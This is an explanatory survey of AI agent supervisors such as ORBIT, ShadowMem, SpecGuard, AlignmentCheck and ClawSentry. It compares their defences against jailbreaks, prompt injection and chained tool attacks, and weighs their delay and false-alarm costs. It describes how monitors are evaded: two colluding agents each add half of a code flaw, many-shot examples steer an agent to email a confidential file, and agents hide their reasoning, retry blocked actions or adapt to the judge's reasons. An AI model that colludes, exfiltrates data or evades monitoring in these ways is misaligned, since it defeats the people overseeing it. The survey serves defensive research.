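How well a supervisor can monitor a session after the first prompt depends on how much of the session's history it receives, and in what form. Developers designed the systems below to counter other attacks, including multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection and chains of tool calls. None of the results includes a separate figure for many-shot jailbreaks, so any conclusion about those attacks is an inference.

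### One action or the whole history

*ORBIT* compares the two extremes, a monitor that uses none of an agent's earlier messages and a guardian that uses all of them. Both send each new message or tool call to a small judge model, GPT-5 Nano. The guardian also keeps a log of every message each agent has produced, with its turn number, and gives the judge this log before the new message or tool call. It then adds the new message to the log whatever the verdict, so a blocked message still counts as evidence later.

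In both designs, the judge returns a suspicion score from 0 (clearly harmless) to 1 (clearly malicious) with a short reason. The software blocks anything that reaches a threshold, 0.5 by default. A blocked tool call doesn't run, and the software tells the agent that it was blocked. The judge's instructions can describe the type of attack to look for, or give only a general checklist if the defender doesn't know what to expect.

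*ORBIT* reports how often attacks succeeded, not how often the supervisors detected them. The table gives its results for four attacks. The figures for the two attacks on shared code are comparable because both used the same worker model and tasks. The other two attacks each used a different model.

| Attack | No defence | Monitor | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user requests a harmful task in a web browser (100 tasks) | 36% | 10% | 9% |
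| A user requests malware (160 tasks) | 11.2% | 0% | 0% |
| One compromised agent hides a security flaw in shared code (50 tasks) | 72% | 12% | 12% |
| Two agents each contribute half of a flaw (50 tasks) | 30% | 30% | 34% |

The full history made no measurable difference. The compromised agents had orders to spread the flaw over several edits, yet the monitor stopped as many of them as the guardian did, probably because a single edit often looks suspicious by itself, for example when it adds a command that runs arbitrary text as code.

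Neither supervisor helped against the two colluding agents. In one case, the first agent leaves a safety check out of a shared function, and the second calls that function without doing the check. Each change looks like ordinary work on its own. The guardian keeps a separate log for each agent, so no log contains both halves of the flaw. A guardian with a single log for the whole group might do better, but it was not among the four defences that *ORBIT* compared.

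The table shows how the number of false alarms on 50 harmless coding tasks changed with the threshold, alongside the success rate of the single compromised agent.

| Threshold | Monitor: attacks that succeed | Monitor: false alarms | Guardian: attacks that succeed | Guardian: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 12% | 31 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 24% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 32% | 4 |

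At the lowest threshold, the monitor raised at least one false alarm on 14 of the 50 tasks, and the agents recovered by trying a different approach. However, a jailbroken agent can also try again after the monitor correctly flags it.

These results probably overstate both supervisors' performance, as *ORBIT* acknowledges, because its attacks follow fixed templates and don't adapt to the defence. They may also understate the value of history, since a stronger judge than GPT-5 Nano might make better use of it.

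*ORBIT* does not include many-shot jailbreaking in its list of attacks, but the results for harmful requests suggest that a judge can often stop an agent that has agreed to do something harmful, perhaps regardless of why it agreed. The monitor also has some protection from the jailbreak's examples, because it receives only what the agent writes or does. The guardian's log, as the paper defines it, likewise contains the agent's own messages but not the text that influenced them. However, if an agent takes the same improper step fifty times without being blocked, the log itself becomes a long series of examples that make the step look normal.

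### A compact security record

In a session of 20 steps, the guardian reads the first step 20 times, and its input grows with every turn. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, avoid this by keeping a short record of whatever matters for security. Their system, ShadowMem, works as follows:

1. The worker agent proposes an action.
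2. A memory manager reads the existing record and the latest step, then writes a new record that replaces the old one.
3. A judge reads the new record and the proposed action, and approves or rejects the action with a reason.
4. If the judge approves, the software runs the action. If not, it stops the session and reports the reason to a person.

In the paper's notation, the two parts are:

m(t) = M(m(t−1), s(t−1))

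d(t) = J(a(t) | m(t))

Here m(t) is the record at step t, s(t−1) is the previous step (the action, its result and any new user message), a(t) is the proposed action and d(t) is the verdict. M is the memory manager and J is the judge. Because J reads m(t) instead of the whole history, its input stays short however long the session lasts.

The record covers the user's intent, relevant facts and possible matches with known types of attack. The manager has to record facts before anyone knows whether they will matter. For example, a file's confidentiality matters little when the agent is looking for the file, but may determine whether the agent can email it two steps later.

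Wang and colleagues therefore trained the manager on later verdicts as well as the current one. The reward for a record at step t adds up the correct verdicts from that step on, with less weight for more distant ones:

R(t) = Σ γ^(k−t) × [verdict at step k is correct], for every step k from t to the end

The bracket is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. With γ at 0.25, the current verdict counts for 1, the next for 0.25 and the one after for about 0.06. Setting γ to zero, so that only the current verdict counted, raised the attack success rate from 8.3% to 12.5%. Setting it to 0.99 raised the rate to 16.7%, because nearly equal weights for all later steps made the training signal noisy. The researchers also penalised records longer than 2,500 characters. Doubling that penalty raised the rate to 20.8%, because the manager then left out facts that the judge needed.

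The main test used chained tool attacks against an agent running on GPT-5.1. In these attacks, a user asks for a series of tool calls that each look harmless but together do damage. Without a defence, every attack succeeded. An untrained judge that read the full history let 62.5% through. Training the same judge reduced this to 16.7%, and adding a trained memory manager reduced it to 8.3%. Without training, the manager and judge together stopped every attack, but only by blocking every legitimate task too. Both ran on Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a developer to run locally.

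The test was small. The paper's data split leaves 41 attack tasks for testing, but every attack success rate in this comparison is a multiple of 1/24. If the test used 24 attacks, ShadowMem missed two and the trained judge with the full history missed four. With two misses in 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 1% to 27%. The fall from 100% is therefore convincing, but the test does not establish that the record works better than giving a trained judge the full history.

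A second test used prompt injection. The attacker placed misleading messages in successive tool results, each preparing the agent for the next. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on all three worker models. With ShadowMem, none succeeded. The record of the user's intent was especially important here. Removing it raised the average success rate across all the injection attacks on one worker model from 0.7% to 7.5%. Against the chained attacks, the list of known attack types mattered more, and removing it raised the rate from 8.3% to 20.8%.

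Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. When the attacker could read the record and the judge's reasons, and used a strong coding agent to revise the attack, 25% of the chained attacks succeeded. The successful attacks used innocent explanations that nothing in the session could confirm or refute. ShadowMem is therefore most reliable when the evidence of harm is in the session.

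The paper excludes jailbreaks that only produce harmful text and does not test many-shot prompts. Its longest attack had 24 turns. The design could still help against many-shot attacks, because the manager could reduce two hundred examples to a single line, such as "the document shows an assistant sending files outside without approval". The judge would then receive a description of the pattern without reading the examples.

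But the manager does have to read the examples, and they could steer it too, since it is also a language model. In the LongGuard tests, many-shot prompts usually stopped one guardrail model from giving a readable verdict. When ShadowMem's manager produces output that the software can't read, the software keeps the previous record. If a document of examples had that effect on the manager, the record would contain nothing about the document, and the judge would decide from outdated information. Stopping the session would be safer, and it would match how the software already rejects an action when it can't read the judge's verdict.

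### Fixed patterns across turns

Another way to avoid rereading is to decide in advance which sequences of events are forbidden and track only those. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for multi-turn jailbreaks. The system first turns each exchange into 15 true-or-false facts, none of which is a verdict on the whole conversation. They include whether the user has set a harmful goal, whether the user has asked the assistant to carry something out, whether the assistant has given procedural detail, and whether it has effectively refused.

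Ten written patterns then define which combinations of facts are forbidden. Four patterns apply to a single turn, meaning one user message and its reply, and six link two neighbouring turns. Li and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A pattern that links two turns can have this form:

F(p ∧ X q)

F means "at some point", ∧ means "and", and X means "in the next turn". The formula is true if p holds in some turn and q holds in the turn after it. Suppose p stands for "the user has asked for a harmful procedure" and q for "the assistant has given procedural detail". If p holds in turn 7 and q holds in turn 8, the formula is true.

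The system compiles each pattern into a simple program with a few states. For this example, the program begins at rest, moves to a waiting state when p is true, and raises an alarm if q is true one turn later. If q is false, it returns to rest, unless p is true again. It never rereads the conversation, because its current state contains everything it needs. Some of the 15 facts also summarise earlier turns, such as whether an earlier goal is still active, so a pattern about neighbouring turns can depend on a goal the user set much earlier.

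Every pattern requires evidence from the assistant's reply, so a harmful request that the assistant refuses does not raise an alarm. This should prevent many false alarms about conversations on sensitive subjects. In live use, the system holds back each reply until the check finishes. It can also check stored conversations. Each alarm lists the matching pattern, the turns involved and the text supporting each fact. In the example, a reviewer would know to look at turns 7 and 8 and could check whether the system had interpreted them correctly.

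Li and colleagues, who developed SpecGuard, report that it consistently outperformed representative open-source guardrail models on several multi-turn safety benchmarks while keeping false alarms under control. They gave all the systems the same inputs, which makes the comparison fairer. They also found that SpecGuard's live check and later review agreed when applied to the same conversation. This shows that the system applies its patterns consistently, but not that the patterns cover every jailbreak.

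The headline result pools multi-turn attacks and gives no separate rate for many-shot prompts. Li and colleagues mention many-shot jailbreaking as an attack spread over turns that each look innocent, but in the version Anil and colleagues described, the whole invented dialogue arrives in one message. SpecGuard treats that message as one turn. The invented replies are part of the user's message, so they don't count as evidence from the assistant, and only the four single-turn patterns can match when the real reply arrives.

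Those four may be enough. If the final request is openly harmful and the assistant answers it in detail, both facts are present in the same turn, and adding more examples doesn't change how a fixed pattern matches them. The weak point is the step that turns language into facts, since a final request such as "now the next one" may not register as harmful. Because SpecGuard monitors what the assistant says, it also offers less protection when a jailbroken agent causes harm through a tool call and then gives the user an ordinary reply.

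### Comparing the agent's reasoning with its task

AlignmentCheck, part of the LlamaFirewall system described by Chennabasappa and colleagues, checks for harm earlier. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to judge from this reasoning whether the agent is still working towards the user's goal. The model's instructions include a few worked examples, so AlignmentCheck uses in-context learning for defence.

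The paper describes an agent that has to plan a five-day beach trip. The agent opens a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to summarise the user's past conversations and send them to an outside address. If PromptGuard 2 misses the injection, the agent may begin to summarise the conversations. AlignmentCheck then stops the agent before it makes the web request that would send the summary, because the agent's reasoning no longer has anything to do with a beach trip.

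This approach doesn't require the supervisor to recognise the attack. An injection that uses new wording still has to change what the agent does, and AlignmentCheck checks for that change. The approach does depend on the agent's reasoning being available and reflecting what the agent is about to do. If the agent hides its reasoning or writes a misleading account of it, the supervisor has much less evidence to judge by.

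Chennabasappa and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall's injection defences on their own and external datasets. They describe AlignmentCheck as experimental, but report that it was better than earlier approaches at preventing indirect injections in general scenarios. This claim does not cover many-shot jailbreaks.

Comparing the agent's actions with the user's goal does not catch a plain many-shot jailbreak. The user is the attacker and the harmful request is the goal, so an agent that complies is doing what the user asked, and there is no difference to detect. In its list of risks, LlamaFirewall assigns direct jailbreaks to PromptGuard alone.

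AlignmentCheck should be more useful when the examples reach the agent in a document, because the user's goal is then still legitimate. But examples can be harder to catch than an injected instruction, which gives the agent a new goal that will probably show up in its reasoning, while examples may change how the agent thinks the original task should be done. If the agent reasons that sending the file to a supplier is "how we handle these requests", a supervisor could mistake the step for part of the job. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether examples are harder to catch in this way.

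### Fixed rules first, model review for the rest

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the effects of an agent's actions. It is a gateway between an agent and its tools. Before a tool call runs, the gateway can allow it, block it or defer the decision. The agent has to wait for the answer, so this is a blocking check.

The check has three levels:

1. Fixed rules handle the clear cases.
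2. A language model reviews cases that the rules leave unresolved, with those rules as its guide.
3. If the case is still unclear, a reviewing agent looks for further evidence, for instance by reading related files.

In the published tests, a model had to review only 13.8% of the volume at the first level, and 1.37% reached the third level. The reviewing agent can read but not change anything, and the gateway keeps the final decision. This limits the damage if an attacker misleads the reviewer, because the reviewer has no tools for sending files or running commands.

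ClawSentry also checks "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. Before an agent uses a package for the first time, fixed rules search it for signs of danger. If the rules are inconclusive, a model reviews the package, but it can't discard the evidence the rules found.

ClawSentry keeps a separate memory of blocked actions, recording what each would have done and to what, so that it can recognise when an agent tries again. Suppose it stops an agent from deleting a folder of passwords, and the agent then writes a short script to delete the same folder. The gateway can recognise the second attempt by its effect and target, even though the wording and tool have changed. It sends uncertain matches to the third level. A supervisor that judges each call separately might also block the second attempt, but it couldn't detect that the agent was repeating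 a blocked action.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ClawSentry against malicious skills with two sets of tests. On SkillInject, they hid harmful instructions inside otherwise legitimate tasks for Codex with GPT-5.4. ClawSentry reduced the attack success rate from 39.55% to 2.61%, with almost no loss of completed tasks. On SkillsSafety, they tested five agents, and between 33.5% and 49.7% of the attacks succeeded without protection, compared with 9.09% to 15.03% with ClawSentry.

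The difference between the two results is a reason not to rely on the better one, but even in the less favourable test the system stopped most attacks that would otherwise have worked. The researchers also replaced the reviewing model with models from five providers, and the attack success rate ranged from 11.11% to 17.24%. The choice of reviewer matters, but the defence did not fail with any of the five.

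ClawSentry's scope excludes direct jailbreaks of the model, so it doesn't cover a plain many-shot prompt that produces only text. If the same prompt leads the agent to delete or send something, the gateway still checks that tool call. A fixed rule against mailing confidential files to outside recipients gives the same result whether the prompt contains 256 examples or none. Fixed rules are the part of the design most likely to work against many-shot attacks, but they cover only the actions someone has written them for, and a language model has to judge the rest.

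### One document and six supervisors

An example shows how these designs differ. An employee asks an office agent to write a one-page summary of a handbook on working with suppliers. Someone has added two hundred short examples to the handbook. In each one, an employee asks about a document, and an assistant sends it to an outside address without asking anyone. The handbook contains no commands or suspicious phrases, so PromptGuard 2 might well let it through.

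Suppose the examples work. The agent reads the handbook, searches for the company's confidential price list, looks up a supplier's address and prepares an email with the list attached. The table shows what each supervisor would receive and its most likely decision. Nobody has run this test, so the decisions are predictions based on the supervisors' designs.

| Supervisor | What it receives | Likely decision |
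|---|---|---|
| ORBIT's monitor | Only the call that sends the email | Uncertain. Sending an attachment is routine office work, so the score may stay below 0.5 |
| ORBIT's guardian | The same call, plus the agent's earlier messages | Block, if the judge notices that the agent moved from a summary to a price list |
| ShadowMem | A short record: the user wants a summary, the price list is confidential, the recipient is outside the company | Allow the searches, reject the email |
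| SpecGuard | The user's request and the agent's written reply | No alarm. The request is innocent and the reply may be an ordinary summary |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's goal and the agent's reasoning | Stop the agent when it starts looking for the price list, unless the reasoning presents this as part of the task |
| ClawSentry | The call that sends the email, checked against fixed rules | Block, if a rule covers confidential attachments. Otherwise, send the case to a model |

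ShadowMem's row in the table has some direct support. In one of its tests, a user asked an office agent, one step at a time, to find a confidential strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to that person. ShadowMem approved the first two steps and rejected the third. The attack came from the user's requests and involved no examples, but the final decision was the same kind as the one in the table.

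The supervisors also differ in when they act. AlignmentCheck could stop the agent two steps before the email. The others in the table that catch the attack would do so only at the last step, which is early enough only if the system holds the email until the supervisor reaches a verdict. In ShadowMem's tests, most first alarms came at the harmful step or right next to it. In the email attack, a difference of one step could decide whether the alarm came before or after the file was sent.

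If ClawSentry blocks the email, the agent may try to upload the price list to a file-sharing site. The email and the upload would move the same file outside the company, so ClawSentry's memory of blocked actions could connect them. ORBIT's monitor would judge the upload without considering the earlier attempt to send the email.

The employee could also be the attacker, pasting the same two hundred examples into the prompt and ending with a request to send the price list to an outside address. AlignmentCheck would then have no legitimate goal to compare with the agent's reasoning, so it may find nothing wrong. ShadowMem records the user's stated intent, but its instructions also warn about confidential files being sent out under innocent pretexts, so it could still reject the email. ClawSentry's rule would still apply because it concerns the file and the recipient, not the reason for sending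 it. SpecGuard would now have a suspicious request to work with, but if it receives only the written reply, the email may already have been sent by the time it checks.

An attack is harder to catch when the agent sends files to suppliers every day. A rule against all outside email would stop the agent's normal work, and an email with an attachment would look ordinary to most of these supervisors. To catch the attack, a supervisor would need one of two facts: that this file must not leave the company, or that the employee asked only for a summary. The developer can supply the first as a rule, but the supervisor has to get the second from the session and retain it while the agent reads two hundred examples that suggest otherwise.

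## What supervision costs in delay, computing and usefulness

Holding an email until a supervisor has judged it keeps the user waiting. The supervisor also needs computing power to read the session, and it will sometimes stop a legitimate email. A defence against many-shot attacks can also weaken the model's ability to learn from many examples in the context, which the attack exploits but people also use for ordinary work.

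A supervisor that needs little extra computing can still make agents much less useful. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared ShadowMem with other defences against prompt injection on three worker models. PI-Detector, a classifier, processed only 200 to 300 extra tokens per harmless task, but agents using it completed 24% to 30% of those tasks, compared with 62% to 87% with no defence. ShadowMem processed 3,400 to 4,800 extra tokens per task and lowered the completion rate by less than 3 percentage points.

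Nobody appears to have measured all three effects (added delay, extra computing and lost usefulness) for a supervisor tuned to catch many-shot attacks. The published figures come from supervisors built for other attacks or for jailbreaks in general, so they may not apply to many-shot attacks.

### Blocking, parallel and two-stage checks

A blocking check adds its full running time to every step. In a task of 50 steps, a one-second check adds 50 seconds. That makes the task 10% longer if each step already takes ten seconds, but three times as long if each takes half a second.

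A parallel check avoids this delay, but if it takes a second and the mail server accepts the message in a fifth of a second, the alarm comes too late to stop the message. ClawSentry uses both kinds of check, since it also reviews the results of tool calls after they have run. Wang, Wei and colleagues point out that this later review can't undo anything. It can alert the operator and, if it finishes before the agent's next action, make the next check stricter. A parallel check therefore suits edits the user can reverse, but is a poor choice for payments, sent messages or deletions without a backup.

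The supervisor can run some checks while the worker agent is busy, which reduces the delay. When the worker fetches a document, the supervisor can check it while the worker writes its next tool call, and the software can hold the call until the check is complete. If writing takes three seconds and the check takes one, the check adds no delay. If the supervisor finds an attack in the document, the software discards both the document and the call. This doesn't work for checks on the call itself, because the worker has to write the call first.

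A developer could also make the agent wait for a check only before actions that are hard to reverse. If five of the 50 steps need a check, a one-second check adds five seconds instead of 50. But it is hard to decide which actions qualify. In the beach-trip example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, the hijacked agent would have sent out the user's chat history inside an ordinary web request, which looks like reading a page. The researchers are exploring checks that run only in high-stakes situations to reduce AlignmentCheck's overhead.

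Cascades, which use a small model first and a larger one only when needed, reduce the average delay instead:

average delay = t₁ + e × t₂

Here t₁ is the small model's time per step, t₂ is the large model's, and e is the share of steps that the small model passes on. Suppose the small model takes 50 milliseconds, the large one takes two seconds, and 5% of steps need both. The average delay is then 150 milliseconds per step, or 7.5 seconds over 50 steps, compared with 100 seconds if the large model checked everything. However, checking a step that needs both models still takes just over two seconds.

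This kind of cascade also reduces false alarms, because both models have to make the same mistake. If the small model flags 5% of harmless steps and the large one wrongly confirms 2% of those, only 0.1% of harmless steps end in a false alarm. But the cascade can miss more attacks than either model would alone, because an attack gets through if either one misses it. If the small model catches 80% of attacks and the large one confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 72%. A small model trained to spot suspicious phrases might pass a many-shot prompt written as plain questions and answers, and the large model would then never receive it.

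ClawSentry's three-level cascade saves computing by sending only some events to a language model. Over 300 test runs, its fixed rules handled 8,310 events. A language model reviewed 1,036 of these, and 114 went on to the reviewing agent. That is about 28 events and fewer than four model requests per run. Across all five reviewing models, between 12.2% and 15.5% of events led to a model request. These runs used attack cases, so the share may differ in ordinary work. The number of requests also doesn't measure time or money, since the reviewing agent may read several files before it decides. Wang, Wei and colleagues reported volume instead because queues and rate limits at outside providers would have dominated any figures for time or money.

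*LongGuard* uses a cascade that runs in the opposite direction, applying its chunked reading or sharpened attention only to texts that a first full reading passed as safe. This catches more attacks, but nearly all legitimate long prompts go through both stages, so most of the extra delay and computing falls on ordinary users' requests.

### Tokens over a 50-step task

The amount a supervisor reads depends on how much of the history it receives. Suppose a task has 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript. A supervisor that reads only the new text processes 50,000 tokens in total. One that rereads the whole history at every step processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on:

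1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,000 × (50 × 51 / 2) = 1,275,000

| What the supervisor reads | Tokens over 50 steps |
|---|---|
| The new text at each step | 50,000 |
| A short record and the new text at each step | about 115,000 |
| The whole history at every tenth step | 150,000 |
| The whole history at every step | 1,275,000 |

The second row assumes a record of 600 tokens, or roughly 2,500 characters, the length above which ShadowMem's training penalises a record. At each step, one model reads the old record and the new text, then writes a new record. A judge reads the new record with a proposed action of 100 tokens. The method in the third row needs little computing, but up to nine steps can pass between full readings.

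If the task grows to 100 steps, the tokens needed to read only new text double to 100,000, while those needed to reread everything quadruple to just over five million. Wang, Jiang and colleagues make the same point more generally, that the tokens needed for rereading grow with the square of the number of turns, while those needed to keep a short record grow in proportion to the number of turns.

Their measured saving is smaller than this arithmetic suggests. In the test with chained tool attacks, ShadowMem used 7,000 extra tokens per task, while a trained judge with the full history used 12,900, about 1.8 times as many. The attacks averaged only 3.4 turns, so the history had little time to grow. The saving should increase in longer sessions, but the test included no attack longer than 24 turns.

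Token counts can exaggerate the computing needed for rereading. The worker agent also rereads its own history at every step, and the software that runs a model can often reuse its calculations for text that hasn't changed. ShadowMem runs on a local model with four billion parameters, so processing its tokens takes far less computing than processing the same number on a frontier model. Two other defences in the comparison, MELON and IPIGuard, used about as many tokens as ShadowMem when there was no attack, but sent them to the worker agent's own model.

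A low token count can also mean that a defence is blocking harmless work. In the prompt-injection test, an untrained version of ShadowMem used 1,400 extra tokens per harmless task, compared with 3,400 for the trained version. The untrained version used fewer because it rejected nearly everything early, and agents completed only 5.4% of their harmless tasks.

Shortening what the supervisor reads saves tokens, but cutting too much can remove information it needs. ShadowMem used 7,900 tokens per task with no penalty on the length of its record. A moderate penalty lowered this to between 7,000 and 7,200 with no loss of security or usefulness. Doubling the usual penalty let more attacks through and lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 94.4% to 83.3%. AlignmentCheck saves computing more crudely, by cutting the agent's record to a fixed length before the judge reads it. In a long session,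 that could remove the part that shows when the agent began to follow a document's examples.

Chunked reading uses extra tokens because the guardrail needs its instructions again for every chunk. The many-shot prompts in the LongGuard tests averaged 26,278 words, which makes 206 chunks of 128 words. If the instructions were 200 words long, the chunks and their instructions would come to about 67,500 words. Adding the first full reading would bring the total to about 3.6 times the length of the prompt. The guardrail can process the chunks at the same time, so the delay need not grow as much as the computing. Sharpening attention takes little more computing than a normal reading, but it caught fewer of the many-shot prompts than chunking did.

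### How small error rates add up

The false alarms that build up when a supervisor scans a long document in pieces also build up over the steps of a task. If each check wrongly flags a harmless input with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Harmless material | Checks | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
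| A 50-step task, one check per step | 50 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| One 26,278-word prompt in 128-word chunks | 206 | 87% | 19% | 2% |
| A 50-step task, six chunks of new text per step | 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |

The last row again uses 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) per step. To keep false alarms to 5% of tasks, a supervisor that checks once per step needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per check, while one that reads the new text in chunks needs a rate of about 0.017%.

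Real errors are not independent, so the formula overstates how many tasks a supervisor interrupts. If the monitor's 27 false alarms in *ORBIT* had fallen on the 50 harmless tasks at random, they would have affected about 21 of them. They affected only 14, because some tasks set off several alarms. However, the tasks a supervisor does interrupt may be nearly impossible to finish. An agent that works on security software all day would be likely to have this problem.

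LongGuard's tests probably understate how often chunking causes false alarms. The researchers had screened the filler text with guardrail models, so its harmless chunks were less likely to trigger alarms than an agent's mail and web pages, which nobody screens this way. Even with the screened filler, chunking lowered PolyGuard's score on one set of long answers from 78.1 to 75.9.

The meaning of a published false alarm rate also depends on whether it applies to each check or to a whole session. On Meta's own test set, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of hijacked agents, with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. If 2.5% were the rate for each check, and the errors were independent, about 72% of harmless 50-step tasks would set off an alarm. On recorded AgentDojo sessions, AlignmentCheck flagged about 10% of the harmless sessions in which the agent had succeeded.

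How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what happens next. ShadowMem stops the session and reports to a person. The agents in ORBIT could try another approach and usually lost little. ClawSentry can defer a decision to a person, but its unattended tests counted every deferral as a block. A developer with someone available to answer might lose less work than in those tests, though answering would take that person's time. If a company runs 200 tasks of 50 steps a day, it makes 10,000 checks, and even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about ten unnecessary interruptions a day.

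### Measured costs

ORBIT defines a defence's overhead as the share of harmless tasks completed without the defence minus the share completed with it. Few studies report results in exactly this form, and their tests differ too much to rank the defences. The table lists the published figures with their test conditions.

| Supervisor | Delay or computing | Effect on harmless work | Test conditions |
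|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 92.4 ms per 512 tokens | Tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 47.0% | Speed on an Nvidia A100 processor; tasks from recorded AgentDojo sessions |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million parameters | 19.3 ms per 512 tokens | No loss | Same |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.86 s and 1.49 s for two steps of one example | Tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1% | Llama 4 Maverick as judge; recorded AgentDojo sessions |
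| PromptGuard 2 (86 million) and AlignmentCheck | No combined figure | Tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7% | Same sessions |
| ShadowMem | 7,000 extra tokens per task | 94.4% of tasks completed | GPT-5.1 as worker, Qwen3-4B as supervisor, chained tool attacks |
| ClawSentry | Model requests equal to 13.8% of events | 98.7% of tasks completed, from 100% | Requests counted on attack cases; tasks run on four coding agents |
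| LongGuard, chunked reading | A second reading, with instructions for each chunk | No figure for harmless many-example prompts | Six guardrail models |
| LongGuard, sharpened attention | Close to one normal reading | No figure for harmless many-example prompts | Same |
| ORBIT's guardian | One judge call per message, with a growing log | 31 false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, and 4 at 0.9 | GPT-5 Nano as judge, 50 harmless coding tasks |
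| Sharma and colleagues' classifiers | 23.7% more computing | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | Anthropic's production traffic |
| Cunningham and colleagues' final system | One-fortieth of the cost of their exchange classifier | 0.05% of requests refused | Anthropic's production traffic |
| Barua and colleagues' GamoraAI | 0.7 to 1.2 s | No figure | Detection of rogue systems on a simulated network |

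The GamoraAI figure gives no information about how long GrootAI, the supervisor in the same paper's jailbreak test, takes to check a conversation.

PromptGuard's speed figures are for a short text. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step needs two scans per step, or 100 over the 50-step task. Running these scans one after another takes about nine seconds with the larger model and two with the smaller. A single many-shot prompt of 70,000 tokens takes almost 13 seconds with the larger model and under three with the smaller. The larger model is slower but gives more protection, reducing successful injections by 57% compared with 41% for the smaller.

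AlignmentCheck sacrifices more usefulness for its protection. Alone, it lowered the success rate of the injections from 17.6% to 2.9%, and together with PromptGuard to 1.75%. Adding it to PromptGuard prevented nearly six more attacks in every hundred, but lost more than four harmless tasks in every hundred. If attacks are rare, users will mostly notice the lost tasks. A smaller judge would be faster, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.2 1B or Llama 3.1 8B blocked so much legitimate work that the agent became much less useful.

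The researchers measured these losses by replaying old sessions. If a scanner flagged any step of a harmless session that had succeeded, they counted the whole task as lost. A live agent might recover from the interruption, so the real loss could be smaller.

ShadowMem's 94.4% completion rate appears to come from only 18 harmless tasks, the number left for testing according to the paper's data split. That would mean one task failed, and the true failure rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 27%, at the 95% confidence level. With the full history, the trained judge had a completion rate of 77.8%, or 14 of 18. The short record may have reduced the judge's false alarms as well as the computing it needed, but a difference of three tasks is weak evidence of fewer false alarms.

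The best evidence on everyday use comes from the two generations of Anthropic's classifiers, whose figures were measured on real traffic. The improvement in refusals from 0.38 percentage points to 0.05% matters more for agents than in chat, because an agent may make many requests per task. If an agent made 50 requests per task, and each had an independent chance of refusal at those rates, the older classifiers would interrupt about 17% of harmless tasks and the newer ones about 2.5%. A supervisor that has to judge deletions and emails as well as weapons questions would probably raise more false alarms.

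### Costs in deployed coding agents

Coding agents make many tool calls in quick succession, so even short checks cause noticeable delay. Delay figures are available from Meta's production use of LlamaFirewall, which includes a code scanner called CodeShield. The scanner checks the code an agent writes for known security flaws, using fixed patterns rather than a language model. A quick scan takes about 60 milliseconds and settles roughly 90% of cases. The rest go to a fuller scan that takes about 300 milliseconds more, so the average delay is around 90 milliseconds.

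One of Meta's examples for CodeShield resembles a many-shot attack, although CodeShield doesn't look for such attacks. An agent finds a popular web page containing insecure code and copies the pattern into its own work. The page contains no instruction, so PromptGuard has nothing to detect. CodeShield rejects the agent's insecure code, and the agent revises it until it passes. The task takes an extra round of work but doesn't fail. A scanner of this kind would also reject the code if the agent had copied the flaw from two hundred examples, as long as the flaw matched one of the scanner's patterns. In a test with 50 pieces of generated code per programming language, CodeShield found 79% of the insecure ones, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

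The delay from OpenAI's Auto-review depends on how often the agent needs to leave its sandbox, because Auto-review checks only certain commands that would run outside it. An agent that edits and tests code locally might rarely wait, while one that constantly installs software or contacts outside services would wait often.

ClawSentry's results on four coding-agent set-ups give the clearest evidence of how much work supervision loses. With harmless tasks and harmless skill packages, each set-up completed between 98.2% and 100% of the 58 tasks, compared with 100% when unprotected. The separate check on new skill packages made more mistakes, wrongly blocking three of 53 harmless packages with one alternative reviewing model and four with another. ClawSentry reuses its verdict on each package until the package or the policy changes, which saves computing, but a wrong block persists until someone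 intervenes.

Supervision reduces task completion more when an attack is present. On SkillInject tasks with hidden instructions, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by less than one percentage point for Codex with GPT-5.4, but by almost 15 for Kimi CLI with Kimi K2.5. A developer therefore can't assume that a supervisor will have as small an effect on one worker agent as on another.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also separated the damage done by the attack from the damage done by the defence. They ran 60 tasks on Codex in four conditions:

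| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No skill package | 43.3% |
| Harmless package | 50.0% |
| Malicious package, no defence | 31.7% |
| Malicious package, with ClawSentry | 25.0% |

The malicious package lowered completion by 18.3 points before ClawSentry intervened, and blocking lowered it by another 6.7 points. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would blame the supervisor for much of the harm the attacker caused.

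In a separate test, warning the agent about a flagged package instead of blocking it raised task completion only from 18.6% to 21.1%, while the attack success rate rose from 8.5% to 24.6%. The warning entered a context that the attacker had already influenced. A document full of examples would create the same problem, although nobody tested one here.

### Losing the benefit of many examples

The simplest defence against many-shot jailbreaks is a shorter context window. Anthropic, which described the attack in 2024, said this would prevent it entirely but rejected the idea because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. A tight limit could also remove earlier tool results that an agent needs to finish its task.

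Anil and colleagues found that performance on harmless tasks follows the same kind of power law as the attack, so the law can be used to roughly estimate the loss. For the company that has a model label invoices from 50 examples, with invented values of C = 2, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the probability of the right label is about 75% after 50 examples and 41% after five. For an attack with C = 10 and the same α, a limit of five examples lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 24% to about 1%, but the same limit loses the company nearly half of its correct labels.

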